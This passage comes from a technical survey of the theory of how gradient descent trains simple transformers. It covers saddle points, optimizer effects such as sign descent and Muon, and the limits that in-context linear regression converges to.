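| Path head: s_f columns during the descent, −b₁α₁ | Favours columns written during the climb | Falls throughout |
| Stage head: match with the current node, about α₂ | Helps detect the root | Rises |
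| Stage head: blank upper half, α₂ | Helps detect the root | Rises |
| Stage head: s_b columns during the climb, c₂α₂ | Keeps the stage at "backward" | Grows, but not steadily; c₂ approaches 1/4 |
| Stage head: s_f columns during the descent, c₁α₂ | Keeps the stage at "forward" | Rises throughout |

The third entry is the exception, because it must be positive in the construction but gradient descent first lowers it. At the first reasoning step of the example, 15 columns carry s_f and only the goal column carries s_b. The correct output is (8, 4). The goal column contributes the 8 in the right place, while most of the edges contribute neither number. When attention is spread evenly, favouring s_b therefore reduces the loss. The slope for the s_f entry at this step is +0.04, so gradient descent lowers it, and the later steps of the climb and the turning point also push it down.

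This changes once the match entry has grown. The head then attends mostly to columns that contain the current node. During the climb, its attention is split mainly between the right edge, whose score includes s_f, and the newest column, whose score includes s_b. Increasing s_f now lowers the loss, so s_f stops falling and starts to rise.

The turning point still pulls b₂ the other way, because the right column carries s_b there. b₂ therefore settles near 1/4, where the two leads are equal. Most of the remaining error comes from the climb when b₂ is below that value, which pushes it up, and from the turning point when b₂ is above it, which pushes it down.

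The penalty constant a approaches 1 for a different reason. At the turning point, the root column's score exceeds an ordinary edge's by (1 − a)α₁. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap settles near log N, up to a constant. The root column then gets roughly as much attention as all ordinary edges combined, and reducing that attention further would help little. Because α₁ keeps growing while the gap stays nearly constant, 1 − a must shrink to 0.

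The stage head first learns to stay in the backward stage during the climb, then to leave it at the turning point. In the first phase, which lasts until e^α₂ reaches √(2N), the constant c₂ is at least 1/2. The s_b columns then score at least as high as the root column at the turning point, so the head still favours the backward stage when the climb is over. This fits the training signal, since the climb has m steps and the turning point is only one. In the second phase, which lasts until e^α₂ reaches N, c₂ drops to between 0.25 and 0.26, and the root column scores higher than the s_b columns at the turning point. After that, c₂ barely changes, and the remaining progress comes from the growth of the scale α₂.

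The bound on training time is weaker than in the backward task:

T = O( (S/η) · (m/ε)^(3/2) · log(N/ε) ).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the loss target 100 times smaller multiplies the bound on iterations by 100 in Theorem 3 and by 1,000 in Theorem 5. The exponent of 3/2 in Theorem 5 comes from the lower bound on how fast the scales α₁ and α₂ grow, which is of order (η/S)(ε/m)^(3/2) per iteration in the last phase. Theorem 5 gives only an upper limit on training time, and the forward task may well train faster. As in the backward task, the leads of the right columns grow in proportion to the weights, so the late-training estimate from that task suggests a loss that shrinks like 1/t. Theorem 5 also requires conditions that Theorem 3 does not: N must be large enough, ε must be below one over some polynomial in N, and the learning rate must be at most of order 1/(mN).

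### Trees that were not in training

Theorems 4 and 6 bound the test loss, where the network reads its own earlier outputs. For the backward task, take any tree with Ñ nodes and a path of length m̃. If training has brought the training loss down to a small enough ε, the test loss on that tree is at most

4 · max{ 1, ((Ñ + m̃ − 1)/(N + m − 2))² } · (m̃/m) · ε.

Suppose training uses 15-node trees of depth 3, and the test tree is a perfect binary tree of depth 6, with 127 nodes. The fraction is 132/16 = 8.25, so the whole factor is about 545. A test loss of 0.01 then requires a training loss of about 0.00002. The bound for the forward task has a similar form. Both theorems also require ε to be below a threshold that depends on the two tree sizes, but neither gives the threshold's value.

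As in the construction, the shape of the tree doesn't matter, because H only pairs labels. The larger tree only adds wrong columns, and a larger μ can outweigh them.

The test tree must, however, take its labels from the same vocabulary of S labels, so "unseen trees" in these theorems means new arrangements of known labels. Every update to B is a combination of products of known embeddings, so if the embedding of a node outside the vocabulary is orthogonal to all of them, its logit with every column is exactly zero. If such a node is the goal, the head spreads its attention evenly, as it did before training. In the depth-6 example, S must therefore be at least 127 during training, even though each training tree uses only 15 labels.

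The experiments used one-hot embeddings and stochastic gradient descent on random perfect binary trees, with these settings:

| Task | Training depth m | Nodes per tree | Vocabulary S | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 4 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Forward | 3 | 15 | 25 | 0.2 |

The test set had 1,024 random trees of various depths and sizes, with up to three children per node. Training and test loss went toward zero on both tasks. The tracked entries changed as described in the proofs, including the dip and recovery of b₂α₁. The agreement on the forward task goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because N = 15 is not very large and the learning rate of 0.2 is well above 1/(mN) = 0.022, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The experiments test generalisation less severely than the depth-6 example does, since a tree with distinct labels can't have more than S nodes. The test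 trees differed from the training trees mostly in shape, and had at most 31 nodes in the backward task and 25 in the forward task.

### How fast can such training be?

Theorems 3 and 5 give upper bounds on training time, and the worked example shows how loose such bounds can be. A matching lower bound would settle the rate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove one for a different task in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*. In their setup, a one-layer transformer (the student) learns to imitate a fixed function (the teacher). To compute each output, the teacher averages K of the D vectors in its input sequence, multiplies the average by a matrix V*, and in some versions applies a simple nonlinear function. A convolution layer with average pooling has this form, as does selecting K fixed positions and averaging them.

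The student starts from zero and trains on the population loss with Gaussian inputs. After an initial period, its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount between

c₁ · KD⁴/(ηT) and c₂ · KD⁴/(ηT)

at iteration T, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. So the loss falls like 1/T, no slower and no faster. The attention weights approach the teacher's at the rate 1/√T, and so does the student's value matrix. The two rates fit together because the loss is quadratic in these errors. The same relation holds in the tree example, where the missing attention shrinks like 1/√t and the loss like 1/t.

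The slow finish has the same cause, because the teacher gives exactly zero weight to most positions and a softmax reaches zero only in the limit. An earlier analysis of a related averaging task, in which the positions to pick out vary from input to input, gave an upper bound of order log(T)/T, with a logarithm like the one in Theorem 3. The tight bound has no logarithm, which is consistent with the late-training estimate for trees, where the logarithm also disappears. But Yang and colleagues prove no lower bound, so the 1/t rate for trees remains an estimate.

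The teacher result trains the value matrix together with the attention, while the tree network's value matrices stay fixed. But the student's attention depends only on positions, not on the contents of the input. Such attention can imitate a pooling layer, but it could not trace a path through a tree whose edges arrive in random order, because the right column is in a different place each time.

The two results also differ in how the number of iterations grows with input length. In the teacher result, doubling the sequence length requires 16 times as many iterations at the same learning rate, and the largest learning rate the theorem allows shrinks like D^(−5/2). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the D⁴ factor to the loss, which sums errors over all D outputs, and to the attention formula, which divides the logits by √D, so the weights have to grow further to have the same effect. In Theorem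 3, the rate depends on the number of nodes in a tree only through a logarithm, but its dependence on the vocabulary size, which must be at least the number of nodes, is not logarithmic.

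## The assumptions behind the proofs, and why the starting point matters

The tree theorems hold for a much simpler network and training procedure than those used for large language models. Yang and colleagues merge the query and key matrices, freeze the value matrices, use orthonormal embeddings, and leave out feedforward layers and residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output). They also average the loss over unlimited data, use perfectly symmetric trees, and train with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Other work often uses linear attention, which drops the softmax, or gradient flow. Each of these simplifications makes a particular step of a proof possible or easier. Researchers have removed every one of them in some setting, but rarely more than a few at a time.

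### Why a product of trained weights cannot start at zero

Take a single weight w with the loss (1 − w)²/2. The slope at w = 0 is −1, so training from zero heads for the solution w = 1 at once. Now replace w with a product of two trained weights, u and v. The loss is (1 − uv)²/2, and gradient flow follows

du/dt = v(1 − uv)

dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

At u = v = 0 both right-hand sides are zero, so u and v don't change, even though the loss is 0.5 there and zero wherever uv = 1. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls if u and v move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs.

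From a small start u = v = σ, the two weights stay equal and u² grows along an S-shaped curve. It reaches one half at time

t = ½ ln(1/σ² − 1),

which is about 2.3 for σ = 0.1 and 4.6 for σ = 0.01. From u = σ and v = −σ, the flow falls back to zero. This requires exact opposites, because u + v grows and u − v shrinks as long as uv is below 1. From u = 0.1 and v = −0.09, both weights first shrink, but the product still reaches one half at about t = 5.3.

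With three factors and the loss (1 − uvw)²/2, training takes far longer. If all three factors start at 0.1, the product reaches one half at about t = 9. If they start at 0.01, it does so at about t = 99. The slope near the origin is now proportional to the square of the weights, so starting with weights ten times smaller takes about ten times as long.

The query-key matrix of a practical transformer is a product W = KᵀQ. The gradient for Q is K times the gradient for W, so if both matrices start at zero, they stay at this saddle point. A merged W has no such saddle point, which is why the tree proof can start from zero. If the tree network of the last section trained Q and K separately, each starting at 0.01 times the identity, the diagonal of the product would start at 0.0001 and grow by about 4.5% per iteration, taking roughly 150 iterations to reach 0.1. The merged matrix reaches 0.1 from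 zero in five iterations.

Merging also affects the path and outcome of training. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), which itself uses a merged matrix, cites a comparison on linear attention in which merged and separate weights followed markedly different trajectories. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* that the two versions can favour different solutions on a classification task.

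Proofs that keep Q and K separate often need a special start instead. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies linear attention and chooses small initial matrices aligned with the main directions of the data, an alignment that a random start lacks. Those directions stay fixed during training and only the scale of Q and K along each of them changes, so the matrix problem effectively splits into many copies of the uv example.

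### When the layers around the attention train too

In the tree proof, more attention to the right column always lowers the loss, because the value matrix is frozen. If the matrix were still changing, more attention to that column might raise or lower the loss, depending on the matrix's values at that point in training.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, analyze training on a simple language task in which the network reads a word over an alphabet of d symbols and decides whether it contains one particular symbol s. Words have no maximum length, and for d = 50 they average 49 symbols. The network has one head, with a merged attention logit αᵢ and an output weight βᵢ for each symbol i. To make a prediction, it multiplies each βᵢ by the share of attention on symbol i, adds the results, and subtracts 1.

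The construction sets βₛ = 2, makes αₛ large and leaves the rest at zero. If s occurs, nearly all attention goes to it and the prediction is close to 2 − 1 = +1; otherwise the prediction is −1.

When all weights start at zero, the attention weights have zero gradient, because the output weights are all equal and the prediction is the same wherever attention goes. The output weights do have a nonzero gradient, because softmax with zero logits returns the average of the inputs rather than zero. Starting from zero therefore still works here even though two sets of weights are trained, but attention can't start learning until the output weights differ.

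Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that several simpler training methods fail. For any fixed output weights, there is a target symbol for which the loss stays above a positive constant, independent of d, when only the attention is trained. The same holds for training only the output weights under fixed attention. For example, under uniform attention, the target symbol s gets 1/49 of the attention in a 49-symbol word that contains it once, but all of the attention in a one-symbol word, so no fixed output weight works for both. Taking one attention step from uniform attention and then fully training the output weights also fails for some target.

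The training schedule that works takes one step on the output weights, one step on the attention, and then more steps on the output weights. The theorem's step sizes are far from those used in practice. For d = 50, a target loss of 0.1 and a first step size of 10, the single attention step needs a size of about 40,000, and the last phase takes about 1,800 steps.

The separate phases are a device of the proof, but ordinary training follows the same order. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together with d = 50, attention began to favour the target at about step 31, after the output weights had separated, and was nearly saturated at step 127. They also ran the plans on other tasks, from random initial weights unless stated otherwise:

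| Training plan | Occurrence of s | Both of two symbols | Even pairs | In-context bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output, attention, output, from zero | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

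The numbers are test accuracies. Even pairs amounts to comparing the first and last symbols of a string, and the bigram task is to predict the token that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. The task with two required symbols is the only exception to the pattern. Its network has four heads, and at random initialization some of them probably attend more to one of the required symbols, so their attention gets a useful gradient without an earlier output step.

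Other proofs use the same lag. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) starts the merged query-key matrix, the value matrix and a feedforward matrix at zero. With a vocabulary of N + 1 tokens, early changes in the attention logits are only of order 1/N², so the proof can treat attention as uniform when computing the other gradients.

### Two stages from a small random start

With separate Q and K, the lag arises because Q and K enter the loss at higher order than the other weights. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer with query, key and value matrices and a two-layer feedforward network. All weights start as random numbers of size ε. When the loss is expanded in powers of ε, the first nonconstant term is ε³ times a product of the value matrix and the two feedforward matrices. Q and K don't appear in this term because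 their logits are so small that softmax is still almost uniform.

So the value and feedforward matrices move first, while Q and K stay nearly still. Chen and Luo prove that, with probability one, the weights escape from zero in finite time under the simplified dynamics. As in the example with three factors, the escape time grows like 1/ε. As the weights escape, the rows of the value matrix align with a single direction that depends on the label-weighted average of the inputs. Q and K start to change substantially only afterwards, and their normalised versions collapse to low rank.

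The escape is better established than the rest of this account. The proof that the rows line up assumes an alignment condition that Chen and Luo checked in experiments but did not derive, and the result about Q and K assumes that the other matrices have already settled.

In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) follow a related network further into training. They train the embeddings and the output matrix as well as separate Q and K, and they keep the softmax. They use simple data in which the next token repeats the current one with probability λ and otherwise comes from a fixed frequency table that doesn't depend on the context.

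The origin is a saddle here too. Because the embeddings and the output matrix form a product of only two factors, the weights escape in a time of order log(1/ε). They approach a second saddle, where the network predicts the overall token frequencies regardless of the current token and Q and K are still near zero. Near this saddle, Q and K obey a matrix version of du/dt = v and dv/dt = u, so they grow exponentially, and attention concentrates on the most frequent token. The embeddings then change in response, gradually weakening this focus.

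Chen and colleagues saw the same cycle in models trained on Wikipedia text and on short stories. Their theorems explain it only for one frequent token and a group of nearly interchangeable rare ones. They also analyze the area around each saddle separately, not the whole cycle at once.

### Symmetry, embeddings and unlimited data

Symmetry in the data and the starting weights means the analysis of the tree example only has to track two quantities, but it also prevents training from reaching any solution that treats labels or heads differently. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's task with two required symbols, initializing at zero gives all four heads the same update at every step, so they stay identical. Together they can do no more than a single head, which cannot express the task, and accuracy ends at 0.68. The two heads of the tree network avoid this problem because their fixed value matrices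 differ from the start.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trap in symmetric data. If all the rare tokens have the same frequency, gradient flow reaches a point where the gradient is zero before the network has learned to tell those tokens apart. Making the frequencies slightly different lets training continue.

Exact symmetry also requires unlimited data. In a finite sample, some labels turn up as the current node more often than others, so entries that symmetry would keep equal become different. A finite-sample proof must therefore also show that the sampled slopes are close enough to the population slopes for the right entry to stand out. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove this for their three-phase plan. The plan needs on the order of d ln d + (ln d)/ε samples to bring the loss below ε, with a fresh batch for the last phase.

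The proof assumes orthonormal embeddings for a narrower reason. Gradient descent updates B, but the proof tracks the logits H = AᵀBA. If the gradient with respect to H is G, a step of size η on B changes H by −ηMGM, where M = AᵀA contains the dot products between embeddings. With orthonormal embeddings, M is the identity, so the change in each logit depends only on the gradient with respect to that logit.

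When the embeddings aren't orthogonal, the logits interfere. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the loss has a nonzero gradient only with respect to the logit for the first node's match with itself. The update to B then raises all four logits by the same amount, so the softmax still doesn't distinguish the two nodes. The construction for these embeddings showed that some B does distinguish them, but this update brings the network no closer to it.

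Many proofs need only approximate orthogonality, which random vectors in many dimensions satisfy with high probability. Others assume exact orthogonality, as does *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025), which leaves random embeddings to future work.

### Linear attention and infinitely small steps

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as attention weights, so the output is a polynomial in the model's weights and the data, and the average gradient can be computed exactly. Zhang and colleagues do this for regression on examples in the prompt, where each entry of the average gradient depends on the data only through a few averages. If the inputs are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and the prompt contains n examples, the main average is 1 + 2/n. With softmax, the same calculation involves the average of a ratio of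 sums of exponentials, which has no simple formula. The tree proof therefore has to use inequalities, which is part of the reason its bounds are so loose.

The change matters because softmax can alter the shape of the loss. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that softmax can create local minima with a high loss, where training can get stuck.

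Linear attention remains popular because it makes other assumptions easier to drop. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) keeps a residual connection and trains two matrices whose product determines the output. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still merges query and key and fixes the value matrix to the identity, but it trains on a finite number of tasks.

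Gradient flow conserves some quantities exactly. In the uv example, u² − v² never changes, so the starting point determines the whole path. Chen and Luo use conservation laws of this kind to rule out starting points that fail to escape. Under gradient descent with step size η, u² − v² is multiplied at each step by 1 − η²(1 − uv)², which is close to 1 when η is small.

Near the solution u = v = 1, gradient descent with a step size above 1 overshoots by more each time and never settles. Proofs for discrete steps therefore limit the step size, as both tree theorems do.

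### Feedforward layers and residual connections

In the tree network, the output is an average of columns, so the missing attention directly bounds the error. With a feedforward layer, it no longer does, because the loss then depends on two sets of weights that change together.

Xu and Chen handle both sets. Their one-layer transformer has a residual connection around the attention and a feedforward layer after it, and it learns to predict the next token in artificial sentences that state facts. Each sentence has an uninformative context token, a subject, a relation and an answer. Attention learns to ignore the context token, giving it a weight of at most 1/d after two iterations, where d is the embedding dimension. The feedforward layer then stores the facts.

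They prove that the training loss falls below 0.001 + (1 + κ)H at some iteration. H is the lowest possible loss, and κ is a constant of at most one half that can be smaller if the final learning rate is smaller. The proof assumes a merged query-key matrix, orthogonal embeddings, a fixed second feedforward matrix and a learning rate that changes twice on a set schedule.

In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train all six matrices of a one-layer transformer, including separate Q and K. They prove that the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every iteration, much faster than the 1/t estimate for trees. The transformer can reach zero loss at finite weights, while the tree network's loss approaches zero only as its weights go to infinity.

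The proof also shows how the residual connection can keep the guaranteed rate above zero. The rate depends on the smallest singular value of the attention output, which is zero when some rows are linear combinations of others. With uniform attention and the identity as the value matrix, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce the output row (0.5, 0.5), so the smallest singular value and the guaranteed rate are zero. Adding the input back gives the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), with singular values 2 and 1.

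This is a local result. Qin and colleagues assume suitable initial weights and leave the question of how to find them to other work.

### Adam and other optimizers

Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent slopes have been, which makes it hard to analyse. Theorists therefore often study sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount η and uses only the sign of the slope to choose the direction.

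In the tree example, the first step of gradient descent moves the diagonal entries about 14 times as far as the others. Sign gradient descent would set the diagonal to η and the others to −η. The pattern would still be right, but the tree proof's bounds on the relative size of the entries would fail for a large vocabulary. If the slopes keep their signs, the loss would also fall exponentially late in training instead of like 1/t, because the diagonal would grow by η at every iteration however small its slope is.

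Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, prove such fast convergence for a softmax head with separate Q and K. Each input has one patch with a signal in a single coordinate, which determines the label, and another with random noise spread over many coordinates. The training loss falls exponentially, but the test loss stays above a constant because the network memorises the noise.

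The sign rule favours noise of this kind because it moves every coordinate by η. The network's response to a noise vector therefore adds up over many coordinates, while its response to the signal grows in only one. Li and colleagues also had to assume sparse data, since the sign rule, unlike gradient descent, depends on the choice of coordinates. They give evidence that Adam behaves the same way, but their theorem assumes noise far stronger than the signal, so it doesn't show that Adam fails on ordinary data.

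Optimizers also change how training passes saddles. Muon, which several recent language models use, aims to make each matrix update equally large in every direction it moves the matrix. For single weights, as in the uv example, this amounts to the sign rule, and the weights grow at constant speed. The product reaches one half at about t = 0.61 from u = v = 0.1, and at about t = 0.70 from u = v = 0.01. The starting size hardly matters any more, although starting at exactly zero still fails.

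Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that this speed has a drawback, because the network no longer learns stronger components before weaker ones. Suppose a network has to learn two independent products with targets 2 and 0.5, and all weights start at 0.01. Under gradient flow, the first product is halfway to its target at t = 2.5 and the second at t = 8.5. Under a simplified Muon, both grow at the same rate from the start. The paper proves the corresponding results for linear attention, where gradient flow learns one head at a time and the simplified Muon learns all of them at once.

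They then trained a two-layer softmax transformer to continue cyclic number sequences with different step lengths, such as 1, 3, 5 (a step of 2) or 8, 7, 6 (a step of −1). The training data included steps of 2 but never steps of −2. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent handled −2 nearly as well as 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on −2, although it had learned the steps in its training data. A theorem about which weights plain gradient descent reaches may therefore not hold for a network trained with Muon, even if both optimizers reach a low training loss.

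### Proofs that follow only the loss

Some convergence proofs avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the weights close to their starting values. The network's output is then nearly linear in the change in the weights, so the squared loss is nearly convex in that change and there are no saddles to escape. This is called the kernel regime because training there amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities between inputs.

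Arda and colleagues analyse a transformer with m heads in this regime. They keep the softmax and use a finite sample, real gradient steps and random initial weights. After each step, they project the weights back into a small region around the start, where each head's attention matrix stays within ρ/√m of its initial value. They also assume that the target function lies in a class that the linearised network can represent.

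Their bound on the training loss has one term that shrinks like 1/√τ after τ steps and others that shrink like 1/√m. The bound doesn't depend on the sequence length, and the number of heads needs to grow only logarithmically with the sample size. This setting is in many respects less idealised than that of the tree theorems.

But the result can't show what algorithm the network learned. In one of Arda and colleagues' experiments, ρ is 3, m is 256 and each head has an 8 × 8 attention matrix with random initial entries of typical size 1. The matrix has a norm of about 8, and training can change it by at most 3/16, or about 2% of that norm. The final attention patterns are therefore almost the same as the random initial ones, and the loss falls because the network combines many of them.

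In Han and Ghoshdastidar's task, a network with one head that learns where to attend can find the target symbol. If the attention is fixed instead, d heads are enough, one for each possible symbol. They prove that a network with fixed attention needs at least a constant times √d heads when the output weights are not too large.

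## In-context regression, where the end point of training has a formula

In the tree task the weights grow without limit, but for in-context regression theorists can write down the exact matrices at which training stops. Each prompt contains n example pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a query input q whose label the network must predict. A hidden rule links inputs to labels, here yᵢ = b·xᵢ, and the vector b changes with every prompt. The network therefore can't store the rule in its weights and has to work it out from the pairs. If the inputs are single numbers, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. Then b is 2, so the answer is 6.

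### One layer as one step of gradient descent

One way to solve the task is to fit a model y = vx to the pairs by gradient descent. If the loss is ½Σ(vxᵢ − yᵢ)² and v starts at 0, one step of size s gives v = sΣyᵢxᵢ and the prediction sΣyᵢxᵢq. In the example, Σyᵢxᵢ is 12, so a step of size 0.2 gives v = 2.4 and the prediction 7.2.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) constructs weights that make one linear attention layer compute exactly this. Each pair shares one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), much as parent and child share a column in the tree network, and the query's token is (q, 0). The query-key matrix is the identity on the input part and zero elsewhere, so the logit of pair i is xᵢ·q. Because the attention is linear, this logit is also the attention weight. The value matrix outputs s times the label, and summing over all pairs gives the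 prediction above. The tree head attends to one exact match, whereas here every pair contributes, weighted by the dot product of its input with the query.

The same layer also subtracts the fitted values from the labels of the pairs. In the example, this leaves errors of −0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. A second layer with the same weights takes a gradient step on these errors and brings the prediction to 5.76, and a third layer brings it to 6.05.

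Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such layers with Adam on random tasks, mostly with ten pairs and ten-dimensional inputs. A single trained layer made almost exactly the same predictions as one gradient step with a well-tuned step size, including on inputs outside the training range. Its weights matched the construction up to a rescaling that doesn't change the layer's output (multiplying the value weights by a constant and dividing the query-key weights by it). The average of the trained and the constructed weights also had the same loss.

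Networks with two and five layers did better than the construction, which takes one step of plain gradient descent per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant, GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. When inputs and labels came in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because the first layer had to merge each input with its label. It also took about ten times as long to train. The match with gradient descent was weaker with softmax attention.

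### The step size with the lowest loss

The construction works for any s, but training does not leave s open. Suppose the inputs and b are single numbers from a standard normal distribution. The prediction is then sS times the correct answer, where S = Σxᵢ². S has mean n and mean square n(n + 2), so the expected squared error is

E(1 − sS)² = 1 − 2ns + n(n + 2)s².

The error is lowest at s = 1/(n + 2), where it equals 2/(n + 2). For n = 8, the best step size is 0.1 and the error is 0.2, compared with 1 for a network that always predicts 0. A step of 1/n = 0.125 is right on average but has an error of 0.25, because it overshoots badly on prompts with a large S. At s = 0.2 the error rises to 1.

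More training can't remove the remaining 0.2. A perfect prediction needs s = 1/S, which differs from prompt to prompt, and a single linear attention layer can't divide by S.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the general version. For standard normal inputs in d dimensions and noisy labels, every set of weights with the lowest possible loss performs one gradient step from zero, with the same step size. The paper's formula for the step size works out to 1/(n + d + 1 + ν), where ν is the variance of the noise. With d = 1 and no noise, this is 1/(n + 2) again.

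Their proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied estimate of b and the result of that one step, so any other estimate gives a higher loss. The rewriting relies on the fact that, for given inputs, the labels are equally likely with all their signs flipped, so every term with an odd number of labels averages to zero. Mahankali and colleagues also show that one gradient step remains optimal when the training labels come from a random neural network instead of a linear rule.

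Ahn and colleagues obtained a similar one-layer result the same year and also studied deeper networks. For two layers with restricted weights, the weights with the lowest loss carry out two steps of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. For more layers, they show only that some weights implementing such an algorithm have a loss gradient that is zero or arbitrarily close to zero.

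All these results describe the loss and not the path that training takes over it. In one dimension the layer has two relevant weights, a query-key weight u and a value weight v, with s = uv/n. Half the expected squared error is

½(1 − 2uv + (1 + 2/n)u²v²),

which for n = 8 is lowest wherever uv = 0.8. But u = v = 0 is a saddle point, and a start with v = −u flows straight into it, as in the two-weight example of the last section. The network then predicts 0 forever, with an error of 1, and the theorem about the lowest loss is still true.

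### Where gradient flow ends

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the population loss reaches a global minimum when the starting weights have a certain form. Their model is one linear attention layer with a residual connection and two trained matrices, a merged query-key matrix and a merged value matrix. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and the labels have no noise.

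At the start, the value matrix is zero except for the entry that copies the label, which is σ. The query-key matrix is zero except for the block that compares inputs, which is σ times a matrix of norm 1 without negative eigenvalues. That matrix can be random. The scale must satisfy

σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2, with Γ = (1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ / n) I,

where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances.

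In one dimension the form of the start means that u and v both equal σ, which rules out opposite signs. The condition on the scale becomes σ²(1 + 2/n) < 2, or σ < 1.26 for n = 8. This holds exactly when the starting loss is below that of a network that always predicts 0. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the weights can't fall back into the saddle. (In one dimension the flow would also converge from a larger σ, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary there.)

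The proof then uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, in which the squared size of the gradient is at least some positive constant times the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum). Where it holds, training can't stall above the minimum, and the excess loss falls exponentially. In the one-dimensional example with n = 8, the squared gradient is exactly 2.5(u² + v²) times the excess loss, so training can get stuck only at the origin. From u = v = 0.1, the product uv reaches 0.4 at about t = 2.2 and 0.79 at about t = 4.4. Training doesn't have to push a softmax to its extreme here, so it doesn't have the slow 1/t finish of the tree task.

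In the limit, the product of the value entry and the query-key block is Γ⁻¹. For a test prompt with m pairs, the network predicts

qᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The theorem also gives the two matrices separately. Infinitely many scalings produce the same predictions, but the flow keeps the norms of the two trained blocks equal, so training reaches only one of these scalings. In the example, u and v both end at √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

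If the inputs vary equally in all directions (isotropic inputs, Λ = I), then Γ⁻¹ is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity. This gives von Oswald and colleagues' construction with a specific step size. Otherwise Γ⁻¹ is not a multiple of the identity, and the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent.

Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. With many pairs in the prompt, one plain step of size η recovers 4η of the first component of b but only η of the second. A step of 0.25 gets the first component right and leaves the second at a quarter of its value. Γ⁻¹ avoids this because it approaches the inverse of Λ, which divides each direction by its own variance. The expected squared errors are as follows, if training and test prompts have the same length:

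| Pairs per prompt | Always predicting 0 | Best plain gradient step | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0.55 | 0 |

### What the formula predicts on other prompts

Because the limit is explicit, its errors on new prompts can be calculated. If the one-dimensional layer is trained on 8 pairs and tested on m pairs, its expected squared error is 0.04 + 1.28/m, which is 0.2 at m = 8. Longer test prompts shrink the second term toward zero but leave the first unchanged, because the trained step size shrinks the answer to 0.8 of its correct value on average at any prompt length. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the excess error over the best linear predictor is of order 1/m + 1/n², where n is the number of training pairs.

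The layer still predicts well when the rule or the distribution of queries changes, though it only approximates the best linear fit if the new rule is nonlinear. Its predictions are poor when the inputs in the pairs come from a new distribution. If all inputs at test time are c times as large as in training, the prediction is about c² times the correct one. Ordinary least squares would be unaffected because it recomputes the scale from each prompt.

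Training on varied inputs doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence when each prompt has its own random variances, and the limit is again one fixed matrix. In one dimension with long prompts, the network predicts kλ times the correct answer, where λ is the variance in that prompt and k is a constant. Training converges to the k that minimises the average of λ(1 − kλ)², which is the mean of λ² divided by the mean of λ³. If λ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, k is 2/6, so on average the prediction is a third of the correct answer.

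Larger networks handle changes in covariance better than the linear layer does. Zhang and colleagues also trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on regression in 20 dimensions. A model trained on one fixed covariance did well on randomly varying ones when the variances were moderate, but failed when they were four or nine times as large. Varied training data helped, but at nine times the variance the model still didn't match least squares. So the formula describes the linear layer and not these larger networks, and whether models pretrained on text do anything similar is a separate question.

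### Several steps through a chain of thought

A single step gives a poor estimate when the prompt contains few pairs. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) changes the task slightly so that the network must output b itself. For standard normal inputs, the best one-layer linear transformer again takes one gradient step, and half its expected squared error is d(d + 1)/(2(n + d + 1)). With 10 dimensions and 20 pairs, this equals 1.77, compared with 5 for always answering zero.

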